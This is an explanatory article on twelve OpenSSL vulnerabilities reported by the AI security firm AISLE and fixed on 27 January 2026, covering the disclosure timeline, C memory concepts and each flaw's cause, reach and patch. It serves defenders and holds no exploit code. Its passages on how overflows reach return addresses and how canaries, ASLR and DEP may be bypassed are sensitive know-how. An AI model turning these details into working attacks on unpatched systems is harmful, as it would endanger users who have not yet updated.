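# The twelve OpenSSL vulnerabilities reported by AISLE and fixed in January 2026

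## OpenSSL and the security release of 27 January 2026

OpenSSL is an open-source toolkit for encryption, digital certificates and secure connections. On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project released new versions that fix twelve security flaws. Researchers at AISLE, a company that uses an AI system to search code for vulnerabilities, had reported all twelve, and an independent researcher had also reported one of them. The project's public notice, *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mráz, 2026), rated one flaw High, one Moderate and ten Low. The most serious could let an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine by sending it a malformed message. Most of the others can crash a program, and two leave part of a file or message unprotected.

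### What OpenSSL is and who uses it

When a browser opens an HTTPS address, it first uses a protocol called TLS to agree on encryption keys with the server and to verify the server's identity from its certificate. TLS is hard to implement correctly, so most developers use an existing library, and OpenSSL is among the most common. Many operating systems, notably Linux distributions, supply it pre-built, according to OpenSSL's *ossl-guide-introduction*.

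Nobody has a full count of OpenSSL's users, because anyone may copy the code without telling the project. In *Share your user story* (2025), staff of the OpenSSL Foundation, one of the bodies behind the project, said they did not know all the uses and asked readers to write in. Replies collected in OpenSSL's *There's still time to share your story* (2025) describe its use in payment terminals in school cafeterias and in a service that sends letters digitally to a printer, which prints and mails them.

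There are partial counts of how widely OpenSSL is used. Ukrop and Peňáz (2025), in *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications*, searched the public documents of two schemes under which laboratories audit security products. They found OpenSSL mentioned in 1,084 of 6,446 certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme for products, and in 819 of 5,049 under FIPS 140, a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. This is about one certificate in six, and nearly one in four among those issued in the past decade. These figures include documents that only describe another library as a fork of OpenSSL, and they leave out products without a certificate. Ericson, in *State of the OpenSSL community*, found that 2,150 of the 7,898 packages in Homebrew, a software collection used mostly on Macs, depend on OpenSSL. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, in *AI found 12 of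 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), cites "industry estimates" that OpenSSL encrypts at least two thirds of internet traffic, but he names no source.

### More than a TLS library

OpenSSL consists of two libraries and a set of command-line tools, as its *ossl-guide-libraries-introduction* describes. The libssl library handles secure connections using TLS, its variant DTLS, and QUIC, a newer protocol that carries much web traffic and has TLS encryption built in. The libcrypto library encrypts, signs and hashes data, and it reads and writes the file formats used for certificates and keys. It also includes functions that have little to do with cryptography, such as the BIO functions, which let a program treat a file and a network connection in the same way. Every program that uses libssl also uses libcrypto, but many programs use libcrypto alone.

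OpenSSL has several dozen command-line tools, including separate commands for secure email, key files, timestamps, and computing and signing file digests. An administrator can therefore use OpenSSL to sign a software package without a network connection.

Four of the formats that libcrypto reads come up repeatedly in the twelve flaws:

- CMS (Cryptographic Message Syntax) is a container for signed or encrypted messages. S/MIME, a standard for secure email, is built on it.
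- PKCS#7 is the older format from which CMS developed. OpenSSL still supports it for programs that have not moved on.
- PKCS#12 bundles a private key with its certificates in one file, usually under a password. People use such files, which often end in .p12 or .pfx, to move an identity from one machine to another.
- A timestamp response is a signed statement from a timestamping service that a certain document existed at a certain time.

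All four use ASN.1, a notation for describing structured data, and its rules for turning that data into bytes. Each value in an ASN.1 file is stored as a type, a length and then the content. The whole number 5, for example, takes one byte to mark the type as an integer, one to give the length as 1, and one to hold the 5. Values can also contain other values, as many do in the long sequence that makes up a certificate.

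Whoever made the file chose all those types and lengths, so a program that reads an untrusted file has to check both. If the standard allows a value of at most 16 bytes and the file contains one of 500, the program must detect this before it copies the value. It must also check the type, because some fields can hold several kinds of value. OpenSSL stores such a field in a structure named ASN1_TYPE, which has a label for the type and a single slot for the value. Depending on the type, the slot contains either the value itself or its address in memory. Code that reads the slot without checking the label may treat a plain number as an address, an error called type confusion.

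### Why a missing check is dangerous in C

Most of OpenSSL's code is in C, a language that gives the programmer direct access to memory. A program's memory is in effect a long row of numbered bytes. A pointer is a variable that holds one of those numbers, and a buffer is a stretch of bytes set aside for data.

If a C program sets aside 64 bytes and then writes to the hundredth, the compiled program counts forward from the buffer's starting address and writes there. Standard C does not store the buffer's size with the pointer, so the machine has no limit to check the write against. Languages such as Java and Rust normally check each access and stop the program if the check fails. C leaves the check to the programmer, which makes each access a little faster but means that any forgotten check could be a vulnerability. A write outside the buffer is called an out-of-bounds write, or a buffer overflow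 if it runs past the end.

The damage an overflow does depends partly on where the buffer lies. The stack is the area of memory that holds the variables of each running function, close to a record of where the program should continue when the function finishes. An overflow on the stack can overwrite that record, and in the worst case an attacker can use this to make the program run their own instructions. The heap is the area for data that a program requests space for as it runs, often because the size is not known beforehand. An overflow there damages whatever lies next to the buffer. Modern compilers and operating systems have defences that turn many attacks of both kinds into crashes, but they do not stop all of them.

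A program can also fail when it reads memory. By convention, a pointer with no valid target has the value NULL, which on ordinary systems means address zero. Operating systems normally block access to that address, so a program that follows a NULL pointer crashes immediately. This is a nuisance in a desktop tool, but on a server that handles requests from thousands of people it can be a denial of service, since anyone able to trigger the crash can do so repeatedly.

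### From private report to public advisory

AISLE builds an automated system that looks for vulnerabilities, checks whether they are real and drafts repairs. It began searching OpenSSL in August 2025, according to *AISLE Discovered 12 out of 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities* (AISLE, 2026). In October 2026 the company announced that it would join Cohere, a developer of language models, through an acquisition. *Enterprise AI models and applications* (AI Engineer) still listed the acquisition as planned that month.

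AISLE's researchers followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, the maintainers confirm the problem and write a fix, and both sides keep the flaw secret until the fix is ready. The description and the fixed version then come out together, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before users can fix it. AISLE sent OpenSSL the steps to reproduce each problem, an analysis of the cause and a proposed patch, and the maintainers coordinated the release with the distributors who package OpenSSL for their own systems. According to Mráz, the earliest report reached OpenSSL on 11 September 2025 and the last two on 8 January 2026.

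Each flaw also received an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that assigns one number to each flaw so that distributors and administrators can be sure they mean the same one. The year in CVE-2025-15467 does not indicate the age of the bug, which may have been in the code for decades.

AISLE's announcements call all twelve flaws "zero-days", which can mislead because news reports often use the term for flaws that attackers exploited before the maintainers had a fix. Fort (2026), in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, defines it more loosely, as a flaw "unknown to the maintainers at time of disclosure". Almost any newly reported vulnerability meets that definition. Mráz mentions no attacks in the advisory. Fort writes that exploits for CVE-2025-15467, the flaw rated High, appeared online soon after OpenSSL published it, when a patch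 was already available.

The process became public on 20 January, when Mráz (2026) announced in *New OpenSSL Releases* that security fixes would come out on Tuesday 27 January between 13:00 and 17:00 UTC and that the highest severity would be High. He gave no details of the flaws. Such a notice lets administrators schedule the update without giving attackers information they could use.

On 27 January, Mráz posted the first version of the *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (2026), which described ten flaws, to oss-security, a public mailing list about the security of open-source software, at 16:20 Central European Time (UTC+1). At 16:48 he posted a corrected version that added CVE-2026-22795 and CVE-2026-22796, the two flaws that AISLE had reported last. He gave no reason for the omission. Users who had already updated did not need to do so again, because the same new versions of OpenSSL fixed all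 twelve flaws. *Debian Security Advisory DSA-6113-1* (Bonaccorso, 2026) listed all twelve for users of the Debian operating system the same day.

OpenSSL later made another substantive change, to the scope of CVE-2025-15467. The advisory had limited the flaw to AuthEnvelopedData, a type of CMS message that combines encryption with a check against tampering. The current entry in *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, OpenSSL's running list of flaws in that version, also includes EnvelopedData, the ordinary type of encrypted CMS message.

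### The twelve flaws

The flaws fall into three groups by what goes wrong in the code. Four write data outside the memory set aside for it. Five crash the program because the code follows a pointer, or reads a value, that it has not checked. In the remaining three, which involve no stray memory access, one command signs only the beginning of a large file, one encryption routine skips the end of a message, and one part of TLS sets aside far more memory than it should. CVE-2025-11187 fits both of the first two groups, since the same missing validation can also lead to a bad pointer, but it is counted in the first because the out-of-bounds write is more serious. The table lists the flaws in this order, with the ratings from the advisory.

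| Identifier | Component | What goes wrong | OpenSSL's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467 | CMS, encrypted messages | An over-long value from the message overflows a fixed-size buffer on the stack | High |
| CVE-2025-11187 | PKCS#12, integrity check | The code trusts a key length given in the file and can overflow a 64-byte buffer on the stack | Moderate |
| CVE-2025-68160 | BIO, line-buffering filter | A long stretch of data without line breaks can lead to a write outside a heap buffer | Low |
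| CVE-2025-69419 | PKCS#12, conversion of a display name | A single zero byte lands just before a heap buffer | Low |
| CVE-2025-15468 | QUIC, cipher lookup | The lookup of an unknown cipher follows a NULL pointer | Low |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Timestamp responses, verification | The code reads a value without checking its ASN.1 type | Low |
| CVE-2025-69421 | PKCS#12, decryption | A function follows a pointer without checking for NULL | Low |
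| CVE-2026-22795 | PKCS#12, parsing | The code reads a value without checking its ASN.1 type | Low |
| CVE-2026-22796 | PKCS#7, signature verification | The code reads a value without checking its ASN.1 type | Low |
| CVE-2025-15469 | `openssl dgst` command | With certain algorithms, the tool signs or verifies only the first 16 MB of a file and reports success | Low |
| CVE-2025-66199 | TLS 1.3, compressed certificates | The other side can force an allocation of up to about 22 MiB per connection | Low |
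| CVE-2025-69418 | OCB, an encryption mode, low-level functions | The last 1 to 15 bytes of a message can stay unencrypted and unauthenticated | Low |

Only two of the twelve vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-15468 in QUIC and CVE-2025-66199 in TLS 1.3, are in the code for secure connections. Seven occur when OpenSSL reads a message, key file or timestamp in an ASN.1-based format, and four of those involve PKCS#12. The other three are in the BIO functions, the OCB routines and a command-line tool.

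A program's exposure therefore depends heavily on which parts of OpenSSL it calls. The maintainers of Node.js, widely used software for running JavaScript on servers, assessed the twelve flaws in *OpenSSL Security Advisory Assessment, January 2026* (2026) and found that three affected them. All three involve PKCS#12 files, which a Node.js user can supply when setting up a TLS connection. The High-rated flaw does not apply because Node.js does not use OpenSSL's CMS functions. The TLS 1.3 flaw does not apply either, because Node.js ships with certificate compression switched off. As PKCS#12 files usually come from a trusted local source, the maintainers decided to include the fixes in regular releases rather than issue special ones. The assessment would be very different for a mail gateway that uses an affected version of OpenSSL to decrypt S/MIME messages from strangers, because the gateway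 routinely reads untrusted CMS data.

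## Four flaws that write outside allocated memory

Four of the twelve flaws can make a program write data outside the memory it has set aside. They are the most serious group in the release and include both flaws that OpenSSL rated above Low. Reading through a bad pointer usually only crashes the program, but after writing to the wrong place, the program may keep running with altered data, and an attacker who can influence the alteration may be able to control what the program does next.

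### What an attacker can overwrite

The return address is the location where the program should continue after a function finishes. It is part of the function's stack frame, a block of the stack that also holds the local variables and the saved contents of some processor registers. On most systems the return address is at a higher memory address than the local variables, so a write that runs past the end of a local buffer moves towards it. A short overflow may only change a neighbouring variable, but a longer one can replace the return address, and the program then jumps to wherever the new value points. Unless an attacker chose that value, the location usually contains nothing usable and the program crashes.

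A buffer on the heap may sit next to text, connection settings or a pointer that the program will follow later, but the heap contains no return addresses. Many systems also store each block's size directly in front of the block, and a wrong value there can disrupt later memory allocations. Because the data next to a buffer varies between programs and even between runs, a stray write on the heap may have no visible effect, or may cause a crash much later in unrelated code.

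One defence against such attacks is the stack canary, a random number that the program places in the stack frame between the local buffers and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address normally changes the canary first. Before the function returns, the program compares the canary with the original number and, if they differ, stops instead of jumping to a damaged address.

With address space layout randomisation (ASLR), the operating system places the program's code, libraries, stack and heap at new addresses each time the program starts, so an attacker who replaces a return address does not know which value to put there. Data execution prevention (DEP) marks the stack and heap as areas from which the processor will not run instructions, so an attacker cannot simply send instructions as data and make the program jump to them.

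None of these measures prevents the overflow itself. A canary only detects it afterwards, and the program then stops, so the attacker still achieves a denial of service. Canaries do not protect the heap. Both canaries and ASLR also rely on secret numbers, which an attacker can learn through a second flaw that reveals the contents of memory.

Canaries are also present only if the compiler adds them. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* recommends stack protection to everyone who compiles C or C++ with GCC or Clang. Defaults vary. According to QNX's *Compiler defenses*, the standard compiler command on QNX, an operating system for cars and industrial equipment, turns the protection on. A developer who calls the underlying compilers directly has to request it. Many distributors and companies compile OpenSSL themselves, so two copies of the same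 version can respond differently to the same overflow. For this reason, Mráz wrote in the advisory that an attacker's chances of running code through either stack overflow depend on the platform.

### CVE-2025-15467: an over-long value in encrypted CMS messages

The sender of an encrypted CMS message chooses the cipher and names it in the message, along with any settings the recipient needs to decrypt it. This flaw concerns AEAD (authenticated encryption with associated data) ciphers, such as AES-GCM. An AEAD cipher encrypts the content and produces a tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect any change to the message.

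AES-GCM needs a different initialization vector (IV) for each message, so that encrypting the same text twice with the same key gives different results. The IV is not secret, and the sender puts it in the message as an ASN.1 value with its own length, normally 12 bytes.

Before decrypting, OpenSSL copies the IV into a buffer on the stack. The buffer holds 16 bytes, according to AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow*, and the vulnerable code did not check that the IV would fit. It called a helper function twice, first to find the IV's length and then to copy the IV. The helper accepts a limit on the number of bytes to copy, but in the second call the code passed the length it had just read from the message instead of the size of the buffer, so the limit had no effect.

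OpenSSL needs the IV to start decrypting a message, but can verify the tag only after processing the message. A forged message would fail the tag check, but the overflow happens before that check, so an attacker needs no valid key. It is also normal for a program to receive encrypted messages from strangers, since anyone with the recipient's public certificate can encrypt one.

The result is a crash or, potentially, remote code execution. Red Hat, which sells a widely used Linux distribution, compiles OpenSSL with stack protection. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467*, this reduces the risk of code execution, but a crash remains possible. AISLE expects that an attacker would probably need another vulnerability to run code, such as one that reveals canary values or memory addresses. *Potentially Critical RCE Vulnerability in OpenSSL* (Ouzan, 2026), published the day after the advisory,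 reports that the security company JFrog achieved code execution in its own tests. Ouzan gives no details of the test system and adds that a real attacker might first have to get past canaries, ASLR and DEP, so JFrog's result is compatible with AISLE's assessment. The flaw is considerably more dangerous on a system without these protections.

A program is exposed only if it uses an affected OpenSSL version to process CMS messages from untrusted senders. Secure email is the obvious case, though a mail program that supports S/MIME is not necessarily vulnerable. Outlook, Apple Mail and Thunderbird all handle CMS messages, but AISLE notes that they may use cryptographic code other than OpenSSL's. Red Hat gives a less obvious example, the PKINIT plugin for Kerberos, a system for logging in to company networks. PKINIT lets users log in with a certificate instead of a password. Red Hat offers no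 workaround that meets its standards, so its customers have to install the update.

#### The correction of 25 February

On 10 February, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix, a German company that works on Linux for embedded devices, reported to OpenSSL that the overflow could be triggered by EnvelopedData messages as well as AuthEnvelopedData, the type designed for AEAD ciphers. *Re: OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)* (Mráz, 2026), the revised text released on 25 February, names both message types and credits Lübbe with the finding. MITRE's official CVE record, *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), has the same wording.

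The fixed releases stayed the same, so anyone who had updated in January was already safe. The correction mattered to organisations that had put off the update because their software did not accept AuthEnvelopedData. An EnvelopedData message can cause the overflow only if it specifies an AEAD cipher, but the sender chooses the cipher, so a company that never uses AES-GCM for its own messages may still receive one that does.

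#### Whether PKCS#7 is affected

The sources disagree about whether programs that use OpenSSL's older PKCS#7 API, a set of functions the library offers to other programs, are vulnerable. The advisory's warning covers applications that parse untrusted "CMS or PKCS#7 content" with AEAD ciphers, and the February text repeats the phrase. On the oss-security mailing list, Demi Marie Obenour asked whether a program that loads a PKCS#7 message and checks its signature was vulnerable. Mráz (2026) replied on 28 January in *Re: OpenSSL Security Advisory*, "No. PKCS7 API is not affected, only CMS API."

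AISLE agrees and rules out PKCS#7 decryption, which does not call the vulnerable function. But Ouzan lists the PKCS#7 decryption function and the `openssl smime` command among the vulnerable cases. Ouzan describes the list as an initial assessment, and the only reproduction in the article used the CMS decryption function. The maintainer and AISLE are probably right. The advisory may be referring to PKCS#7 data rather than the functions that read it, since the two formats overlap and a program can pass PKCS#7 content to a CMS function.

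Mráz's answer applies only to this flaw. Another of the twelve, CVE-2026-22796, is in the code that verifies PKCS#7 signatures. In June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) disclosed another flaw in that code, CVE-2026-45447, which it rated High. The library may free memory that the calling program is still using.

#### The fix

The patch in *File openssl-CVE-2025-15467.patch of Package openssl-3* (Ustinov, 2026) replaces three lines with two. The new code calls the helper once, with the buffer's size as the limit, and rejects the message if the IV is longer than that. Limiting the first copy would not have been enough, because the function then copies the IV to a second location using the same length.

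### CVE-2025-11187: an unchecked key length in PKCS#12 files

A PKCS#12 file usually contains a private key, so its owner needs to know if anyone has tampered with it. The file therefore includes a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of checksum that depends on the file's password. A program that opens the file recalculates the MAC and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, either the password is wrong or the file has changed.

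PBMAC1 (Password-Based Message Authentication Code 1) is a newer way of calculating this MAC. The original PKCS#12 method does not comply with FIPS, as hkario explained in *Implement support for PBMAC1 in PKCS#12*, a request to add PBMAC1 to Mozilla's cryptographic library. Kario's *RFC 9879*, the current specification, says the new method is meant to permit more modern ways of turning a password into a key and to help users comply with regulations. One of these key-derivation methods is PBKDF2, which repeats a calculation many times so that an attacker needs longer to test each guessed password.

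PBKDF2 takes the password and three settings, all of which come from the file:

- the salt, random data that makes the same password produce different keys in different files
- the number of repetitions
- the length of the key to produce

OpenSSL writes the resulting key to a 64-byte buffer on the stack, which is large enough for the key in a correctly made file. *PKCS#12 KeyStore support for RFC 9879* (Fitzsimmons, 2025) quotes a Java developer as saying that the key should be the same length as the MAC's output. The longest output of the standard hash functions fits in 64 bytes. The vulnerable code assumed the key would fit and did not compare the length in the file with the size of the buffer. If the file specifies a longer key, PBKDF2 writes past the end of the buffer by an amount that the file's creator controls.

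Like the CMS flaw, this one occurs before OpenSSL has verified the input. OpenSSL calculates the MAC to check whether it can trust the file, but the calculation uses settings from the file, so the MAC can't protect against a malicious setting. AISLE's *CVE-2025-11187* notes that calling the function that extracts keys and certificates also triggers the calculation, so a program can be vulnerable without requesting a separate integrity check.

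OpenSSL also failed to check the type of the salt. The file format allows either a string of bytes or the identifier of an algorithm that supplies the salt, but OpenSSL assumed the value was always a string of bytes. With any other type, the program follows an invalid or NULL pointer and normally crashes. The overflow is more serious because it may also let an attacker run code.

An attacker has to get a person or a program to open a malicious PKCS#12 file. This is less likely than someone receiving an unwanted email, since PKCS#12 files usually come from a trusted source. However, some websites accept them from customers. Obenour argued in the same mailing-list exchange that uploading a key together with its certificate can be easier than the usual procedure, in which the customer downloads a certificate request, has it signed and uploads the result. Obenour also suspected that some developers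 rely on the format's built-in protection to make untrusted files safe, which would not work here because the error is in the protection itself.

The flaw exists only in OpenSSL 3.4 and later, the versions that support PBMAC1 in PKCS#12 files. According to Node.js, its versions 22, 24 and 25 had the flaw at the time of the assessment because they included OpenSSL 3.5.4. Node.js 20 includes OpenSSL 3.0 and does not have the flaw.

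The patch in Mráz (2026), *File openssl-CVE-2025-11187.patch of Package openssl-3*, adds two checks: the salt must be present and be a string of bytes, and the key length must be present, greater than zero and no more than 64. If either check fails, OpenSSL reports a parsing error before it calculates the key. AISLE's article recommends releases 3.4.1 and 3.5.1, but both still have the flaw. The advisory gives the correct release numbers.

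### CVE-2025-69419: a zero byte in front of a buffer

Each key or certificate in a PKCS#12 file can have a "friendly name", a label such as "Work email 2026" that helps people recognise it. The file stores the name in UTF-16, which uses two bytes for most characters. Many programs use UTF-8, which takes one to four bytes per character, so OpenSSL has a function that converts the name.

Converting the name to UTF-8 can make it shorter or longer. An unaccented Latin letter shrinks from two bytes to one, while a Chinese character grows from two bytes to three. OpenSSL therefore goes through the name twice, first to calculate how much space the UTF-8 version needs and then to write it.

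During the second pass, a helper function needs the amount of space left in the new buffer, but the vulnerable code gave it the number of bytes left to read in the original name. This number can be as low as two when the next character needs three bytes. The helper then returns -1 to indicate that the character does not fit.

C functions often return a positive number for the count of bytes written and a negative number for an error, so the caller has to tell them apart. Here, the code added the -1 to the running length of the name as if it were a count, which could make the length negative. C marks the end of text with a zero byte, so the conversion finished by writing one at the position given by the length. If the length was negative, it wrote that byte before the start of the buffer.

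The attacker can write only this one byte, and its value is always zero. The write may still damage memory and crash the program. Obenour pointed out that researchers had exploited a one-byte overflow before, in Google's Chrome OS. Mráz acknowledged this but called the OpenSSL flaw "much more constrained". A single wrong byte can matter if it changes a size or a pointer, but an attacker who can write only a zero at one location has far fewer options than one who can choose how long an overflow is.

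The flaw is also harder to reach than the previous one. A program has to open an untrusted PKCS#12 file and then call `PKCS12_get_friendlyname()` to read the name. The usual function for opening such files, `PKCS12_parse()`, converts names differently and avoids the error. Node.js uses only `PKCS12_parse()`, so the flaw does not affect it.

*File openssl-CVE-2025-69419.patch of Package openssl-3* (Pocs, 2025) makes the conversion check for a negative value after each character. If it finds one, it releases the buffer and returns no name. The patch adds a similar check to another place where OpenSSL uses the same low-level function to write UTF-8. It does not correct the wrong capacity, so the helper can still fail on a name that would have fitted, but the failure no longer leads to a write outside the buffer.

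The patch is dated 11 December 2025, five days before the date Mráz gives for Fort's report of the flaw. It describes the change only as a check of a return code and does not mention a vulnerability. A developer may have noticed the missing check independently, or Fort may have raised the problem before the formal report, but neither document shows which happened.

### CVE-2025-68160: leftover data in the line-buffering filter

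OpenSSL's BIO functions let a program pass data through a chain of processing steps. Each step, called a BIO, may change or hold the data before passing it to the next, and the last one sends it to a file, a screen or a network connection. The line-buffering filter is a BIO that collects text until it reaches a line break and then passes on the whole line, which is useful for output that people read on a screen.

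The filter stores unfinished lines in a heap buffer. If it receives more text than the buffer can hold, it makes room by passing some to the next BIO. This works as long as the next BIO accepts everything, but sometimes it accepts only part, for example because a network connection is busy. These short writes are normal, and any program that sends data has to handle them.

When a short write left some text unwritten, the vulnerable filter copied all of the remaining text to its buffer without checking the available space (Horman, 2026, *File openssl-CVE-2025-68160.patch of Package openssl-3*). Short lines caused no trouble because the remainder was small. A long stretch of text without a line break could leave more than the buffer had room for, and the copy then ran past the end. The usual result is a crash.

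An attacker can exploit this only if the program has added the filter to a chain, the next BIO can accept less than it receives, and the attacker can influence a large amount of text that passes through. Mráz thinks an attacker is unlikely to control these conditions. OpenSSL does not use the filter by default for TLS connections, so visiting or running an HTTPS website does not normally involve it. OpenSSL's own command-line tools typically add it only on VMS, an operating system from the 1970s that some organisations still run, and only for text output and error messages. The main concern is other companies' software that uses the filter directly, though Node.js, for example, does not.

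The repair took more code than any of the other three because the filter must not lose data. A long line of text is valid input, so the filter cannot reject it as it could a malformed message with an over-long IV. Instead, the new code loops, calculating the free space in the buffer and copying only as much as fits. When the buffer is full, it passes data to the next BIO to make room. If the next BIO cannot accept any data, the filter returns the amount it has taken so far to the calling program, which can send the rest later.

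### The missing checks

In all four flaws, the code used a number without checking it. In the CMS and PBMAC1 code, the number was a length that an attacker could set in a file or message. In the line-buffering filter, it was the amount of leftover text. In the code that converts friendly names, it was an error value that the code treated as a length. Together, the four patches add 53 lines and delete 13.

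The missing comparisons are easy to overlook in normal use. A valid AES-GCM message has an IV that fits into 16 bytes, and a valid PKCS#12 file specifies a key that fits into 64, so both functions handle them correctly. A test can expose the flaws only if it includes a malformed length or a short write at a particular point.

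## Five flaws that crash a program through unchecked pointers or types

Five of the twelve flaws make a program read memory at an address that is wrong or was never set, and AISLE describes all five as crashes. Three are type confusions, and the other two are missing NULL checks.

### The ASN1_TYPE union

A key in a PKCS#12 file can have extra attributes, some containing text and others raw bytes. OpenSSL stores each value in an ASN1_TYPE structure, which has a tag for the value's type and a single slot for the value.

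The slot is a union, a C construct in which several variables share the same bytes of memory. *ASN1_TYPE_get.3* (Schwarze and Henson, 2023), a manual page for the structure, explains that the type determines what those bytes mean. The slot stores a boolean (true or false) directly. Text, raw bytes and most other types need more room, so the slot contains the address of a separate structure with the data.

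The bytes alone do not show whether they are a number or an address. The programmer chooses how to read them, and the C compiler accepts any choice, whatever the tag. In simplified form, the error looks like this:

```
field.type = BOOLEAN
field.slot = 255          (the number that stands for "true")

name = the text stored at address field.slot
```

The last line is correct only if the field contains text. Here the program tries to read text at memory address 255, which most operating systems do not allow, so it crashes. Comparing `field.type` with the expected type first would prevent this.

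Confusing one type with another causes a crash only when one of them is among the few that OpenSSL stores differently. It stores values of most types in the same kind of separate structure, so code that mistakes one of these types for another still follows a valid address and only misinterprets the content.

### CVE-2025-69420: timestamp responses

A digital signature does not prove when someone signed a document, because the signer can set their computer's clock to any date. RFC 3161, an internet standard, describes how to get the time from an independent timestamping service. The user's software sends the service a hash of the document, a short value calculated from its contents. The service, which never receives the document itself, adds the time to the hash, signs both and returns the result.

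Software publishers use these timestamps because their signing certificates expire, often after a few years. A timestamp shows that the publisher signed a program before its certificate expired, so computers can still accept the signature afterwards.

A timestamp response also contains an attribute that identifies the service's certificate, which prevents anyone from substituting a different one. OpenSSL has separate functions for the older and newer forms of this attribute. Both functions checked that the attribute was present, but not that its value was an ASN.1 sequence, as the standard requires. If the value had another type, they could follow an invalid or NULL pointer.

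The flaw affects applications that call `TS_RESP_verify_response()`. An attacker has to supply a malformed response, which could be a timestamp attached to a document that the application checks or a reply from a dishonest timestamping service. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-69420*, a remote attacker can exploit the flaw. Programs that never verify timestamps, including Node.js, are not exposed.

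The patch, *openssl-CVE-2025-69420.patch* (Beck, 2026), changes one line in each function. Each function now treats an attribute of the wrong type as missing, which the calling code already had to handle. Bob Beck, an OpenSSL developer, noted that the report covered only the function for the older form and that the other function had the same error.

### CVE-2026-22795: attributes in PKCS#12 files

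A PKCS#12 file can attach attributes to a key or certificate, including a friendly name and a local key ID. The friendly name is the label involved in CVE-2025-69419, and the local key ID is a string of bytes that shows which certificate belongs to which private key. The vulnerable code assumed that the name was UTF-16 text and the ID a string of bytes, and read both without checking their tags.

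Mráz explains in the advisory that the false address can only lie between 0x00 and 0xFF (0 and 255 in decimal), because an ASN.1 boolean is one byte. An attacker therefore cannot direct the program to a password or key elsewhere in memory. Most operating systems leave the first page of addresses, commonly 4,096 bytes, unmapped. No memory is available there, so any attempt to read from it crashes the program. Some small embedded devices do have readable memory at these low addresses, and a program there might continue with meaningless data instead of crashing.

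Any application that opens untrusted PKCS#12 files in the usual way, with `PKCS12_parse()`, could be affected. This makes the flaw easier to reach than CVE-2025-69419, which requires a separate call to read the friendly name. The Node.js maintainers found all their branches affected, though an attacker would have to get a Node.js program to load a malformed file through the `pfx` option.

*openssl CVE 2026 22795.patch* (Beck, 2026) adds a type check for each of the two attributes. If either has the wrong type, OpenSSL stops processing that part of the file and reports failure.

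### CVE-2026-22796: the message digest in PKCS#7 signatures

The signer of a PKCS#7 message often signs a short list of attributes instead of the content. One attribute, the message digest, contains a hash of the content. The recipient's software hashes the content again, compares the result with the attribute and verifies the signature on the list. If both checks succeed, the content has not changed since signing.

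OpenSSL fetches the stored hash with `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes()`. The hash should be an octet string, the ASN.1 term for a string of bytes, but the function did not check its type. It returned the stored value as the address of an octet string even when the value was something else. The program crashed when the calling code tried to read the hash at that address.

To exploit this flaw, an attacker must send a malformed signed message to a program that verifies it with OpenSSL's PKCS#7 functions. Programs that call `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes()` directly are also affected. Mráz recommends that developers still using the PKCS#7 functions switch to the newer CMS functions. Those who switch still need the January update, because decrypting CMS messages with an old version exposes the program to CVE-2025-15467, the flaw rated High.

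Beck fixed the function in the same patch as the PKCS#12 attributes. He added two lines that make it return NULL if the value is not an octet string, as it already did if the digest was missing.

The patch is dated 7 January 2026, but according to Mráz, Luigino Camastra of AISLE reported both flaws on 8 January. Beck wrote that LibreSSL, the OpenBSD project's separately maintained version of OpenSSL, had already fixed some of these errors, and that a scan of OpenSSL's code for the same pattern had found others. Beck did not specify in the message which errors came from which source. Camastra may have raised the two flaws informally before the recorded date, or the developers may have found them while fixing the timestamp flaw, which he had reported in December.

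The same patch adds a type check to `s_client`, a command-line tool for testing connections. The missing check there has no separate CVE. The tool generates the value from a template in its own code, so an outsider cannot choose the type.

### Whether the type confusions can leak data

Reading the wrong memory can be more serious than a crash if the program sends what it read to the attacker. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw disclosed in 2014, let anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server retrieve pieces of its memory, which could include passwords and private keys.

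Demi Marie Obenour therefore asked on the oss-security mailing list whether CVE-2025-69420 or CVE-2026-22796 could return data from the bad address to the calling program. Mráz replied that OpenSSL did not think an attacker could use either flaw to obtain private data.

He gave no reasons, but the code in the patches supports him. The timestamp functions try to decode whatever they read as a certificate identifier, and the PKCS#7 verification code compares what it reads with a hash. Neither operation sends the data anywhere. OpenSSL cannot rule out one case by examining its own code: a program that calls `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes()` directly and then displays or transmits the result. Even then, the memory at the false address would have to be readable, or the program would crash first.

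### CVE-2025-69421: missing data in PKCS#12 decryption

A PKCS#12 file can contain encrypted sections, each with the encrypted bytes and a description of the encryption method. The function `PKCS12_item_decrypt_d2i_ex()` decrypts these bytes and decodes the result. Its `oct` parameter points to a structure that gives the location and length of the encrypted bytes.

If a malformed file lacks that data, `oct` is NULL. The vulnerable function did not check for this before reading the location and length, so the program crashed. The flaw involves no type confusion, and an attacker cannot choose the address. Mráz rules out code execution and memory disclosure.

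As with CVE-2026-22795, the attacker has to get an application to process a malformed PKCS#12 file. Node.js is affected on all branches because `PKCS12_parse()` calls `PKCS12_item_decrypt_d2i_ex()` internally. A developer may not know that a program uses this function, and searching the program's own code for the function's name does not reliably rule out the flaw.

*File openssl-CVE-2025-69421.patch of Package openssl-3* (Dinh, 2026) adds five lines at the start of the function. If `oct` is NULL, the function now records an error and returns before attempting decryption.

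### CVE-2025-15468: unknown ciphers in QUIC

This is the only one of the five flaws that an attacker can trigger without supplying a file or signed message. It concerns the client hello, the first message of a TLS or QUIC connection, in which the client lists the ciphers it supports. Each cipher has a standard number, and the server picks a cipher from the list that it also supports.

OpenSSL lets a server application examine the client hello before the connection goes any further. The developer registers a callback, which is a function that OpenSSL runs when the message arrives. The callback might record which ciphers the application's visitors support, and it can call `SSL_CIPHER_find()` to turn a cipher's number into a description.

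For a QUIC connection, OpenSSL searches its table of ciphers for the number and then checks whether QUIC permits the cipher it found. If the number is not in the table, the search returns NULL. The vulnerable code did not check for NULL before trying to read the cipher's properties, so the program crashed.

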